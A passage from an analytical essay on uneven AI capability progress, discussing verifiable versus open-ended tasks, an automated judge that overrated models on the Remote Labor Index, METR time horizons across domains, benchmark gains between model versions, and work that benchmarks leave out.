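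### Work that a program cannot grade

A common explanation of jaggedness is that AI improves fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, because developers can then train it on millions of graded attempts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between performance on these verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes a test in which leading AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

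If they are right, the tasks that AI cannot yet do are the ones on which the main method of improvement works badly, so closing the last part of the gap could take far more compute than closing the first.

The Remote Labor Index complicates this account because no program can grade it reliably. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the grading with a judge that opened each piece of work in the proper application and decided whether a client would accept it. The Center adjusted the judge until it agreed with human evaluators on four earlier agents, which scored roughly 3 percent. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 18.8 percent, while human evaluators gave them 6.3 and 8.3 percent, respectively. One project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 supplied a malformed model and an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge can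 miss the flawed model unless it opens the 3D file and knows how to inspect it.

Performance on open-ended work is clearly improving fast. The best score on freelance projects, which are open-ended in the relevant sense, rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. Open-ended performance may have lagged behind performance on verifiable tests because it started later, and the measured difference should shrink from now on, if only because scores of 98 or 99 percent on verifiable tests have almost no room to rise. Accept-or-reject verdicts can also hide progress, since a paper that narrowly misses the standard is rejected just as a hopeless one is. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, which will show whether the reviewers' verdict changes.

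The automated judge's errors also show that correlations can miss mistakes about absolute performance. It ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but exaggerated how much the newest ones could do by a factor of two or three. A general factor calculated from its scores would have looked similar to one calculated from the human verdicts, but anyone using those scores to estimate the distance to full automation would have badly underestimated it.

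### Time horizons across domains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons across several benchmarks. In July 2025, horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a minute or two.

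METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that horizons have grown exponentially in the other domains too. Competence has therefore been rising in many fields together, as premise 4 predicts. But when fields improve at the same rate, the lag between them stays constant. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so if every horizon doubles every four months, computer use will always be about 27 months behind software. The two horizons would still correlate almost perfectly across successive models.

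If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the 27-month delay between these two kinds of task alone corresponds to a gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude in effective compute. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, the fields at either end are about 40 months apart, or 3.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. This is close to Davidson's best guess of 4, but it depends on assumed growth rates that may differ between fields.

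The calculation also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that this doesn't hold for freelance work. When it grouped projects by how long each had taken a professional, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. The models still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it, but they could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Time horizons work well within a field such as software, where long tasks tend to have more steps that can go wrong. Across fields, the kind of task seems to matter more than its length, so there may be no single scale for measuring how far apart the fields are.

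Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI needs to speed up AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's working day. The horizon is based on human times closer to those of a new employee or an outside contractor, who lacks the background knowledge a professional has built up on the job.

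### How weak spots have closed

If a model's weaknesses shrink together, its lowest scores should rise faster than its highest. The change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. Anthropic reports scores for both models on 11 measures, and Fable 5.2 scored higher on all of them. The five on which Fable 5.1 scored lowest rose by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 11 points for the other six.

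High scores have less room to rise, so percentage points exaggerate the contrast. Even in units of σ, which correct for this, the five weakest gained about twice as much as the others (0.68σ compared with 0.34σ). Gains ranged from 0.12σ for knowledge work to 0.98σ for simulated robotics. The price of using the model fell by a fifth between the two versions, which suggests that the improvement came from better training rather than a much larger network.

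The gains could have less favourable explanations. Anthropic chose which benchmarks to present and may have directed training at the old model's weaknesses. The two largest gains were in robotics and reading charts, which both depend on interpreting images, so a single improvement in vision, like one of Thomson's shared elements, could have produced them.

Computer use is the clearest case of a weakness that developers worked to fix. In July 2025, METR found that AI models were far behind in computer use compared with other fields. In the following months, AI companies bought the simulated workplaces that Barber and Denain describe. By late 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 percent on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Center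 for AI Safety, which tested models up to Fable 5, still counted operating professional software among agents' weakest skills.

It is unclear whether targeted training also explains the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Developers could have trained models on thousands of similar puzzles, and they had a strong incentive to do so because both OpenAI and the press treat the result as a mark of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points from an adapted setup, which shows how much a score can depend on fitting a model to a particular test. Hong and colleagues list training for benchmarks, "like a high school student being taught to the SAT", among the reasons why high scores have had less economic effect than people expected.

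Epoch AI's tasks provide a better test because developers probably haven't trained models specifically to do Epoch AI's work. The leading Claude model rose from 65 to 82 percent between the October and November rounds, as expected if a general ability had improved. OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65 percent, even though the newer version is stronger on public benchmarks. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's training carried over to unfamiliar work and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's result fits the "deep" explanation of why benchmark scores rise together, while OpenAI's fits the "contingent" explanation.

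So far, AI has improved at nearly all kinds of task at once, but it has reached a professional standard in some before others. It reached that standard in charts before graphic design, and in coding before transcribing music. Its remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer.

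### What these tests leave out

Mollick notes that this definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The benchmarks largely exclude these too. Davidson's cognitive tasks include the thinking in a plumber's work, but none of the benchmarks covers a plumber's house call. Fable 5.2's robotics score of 64.9 percent comes from a simulation that Anthropic ran itself. A freelance project begins with a written brief and a folder of files, whereas a teacher or a hospital manager spends much of the day finding out what the problem is.

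Leaving out such work probably makes the gap look narrower than it is, because the tasks that are easiest to grade tend to suit AI best. GDPx deliberately omits government and real estate, and covers fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, where its makers expect the most capable models to be worth the most. Kan and colleagues defend this as the right way to track the best models, since many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, but it is the wrong sample for estimating Davidson's gap.

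The Remote Labor Index also counts a small project as much as a large one, whereas Davidson weights tasks by pay. A score of 41.3 percent on the index therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of cognitive work. If projects of this kind account for 30 percent of all pay for cognitive work, and AI can do none of the rest, then Fable 5.2 can do about 12 percent of the total. If AI can also do a fifth of the rest, the figure is 26 percent. Davidson's gap begins at 20 percent, between these two figures, so it is uncertain even whether AI has begun to cross it.
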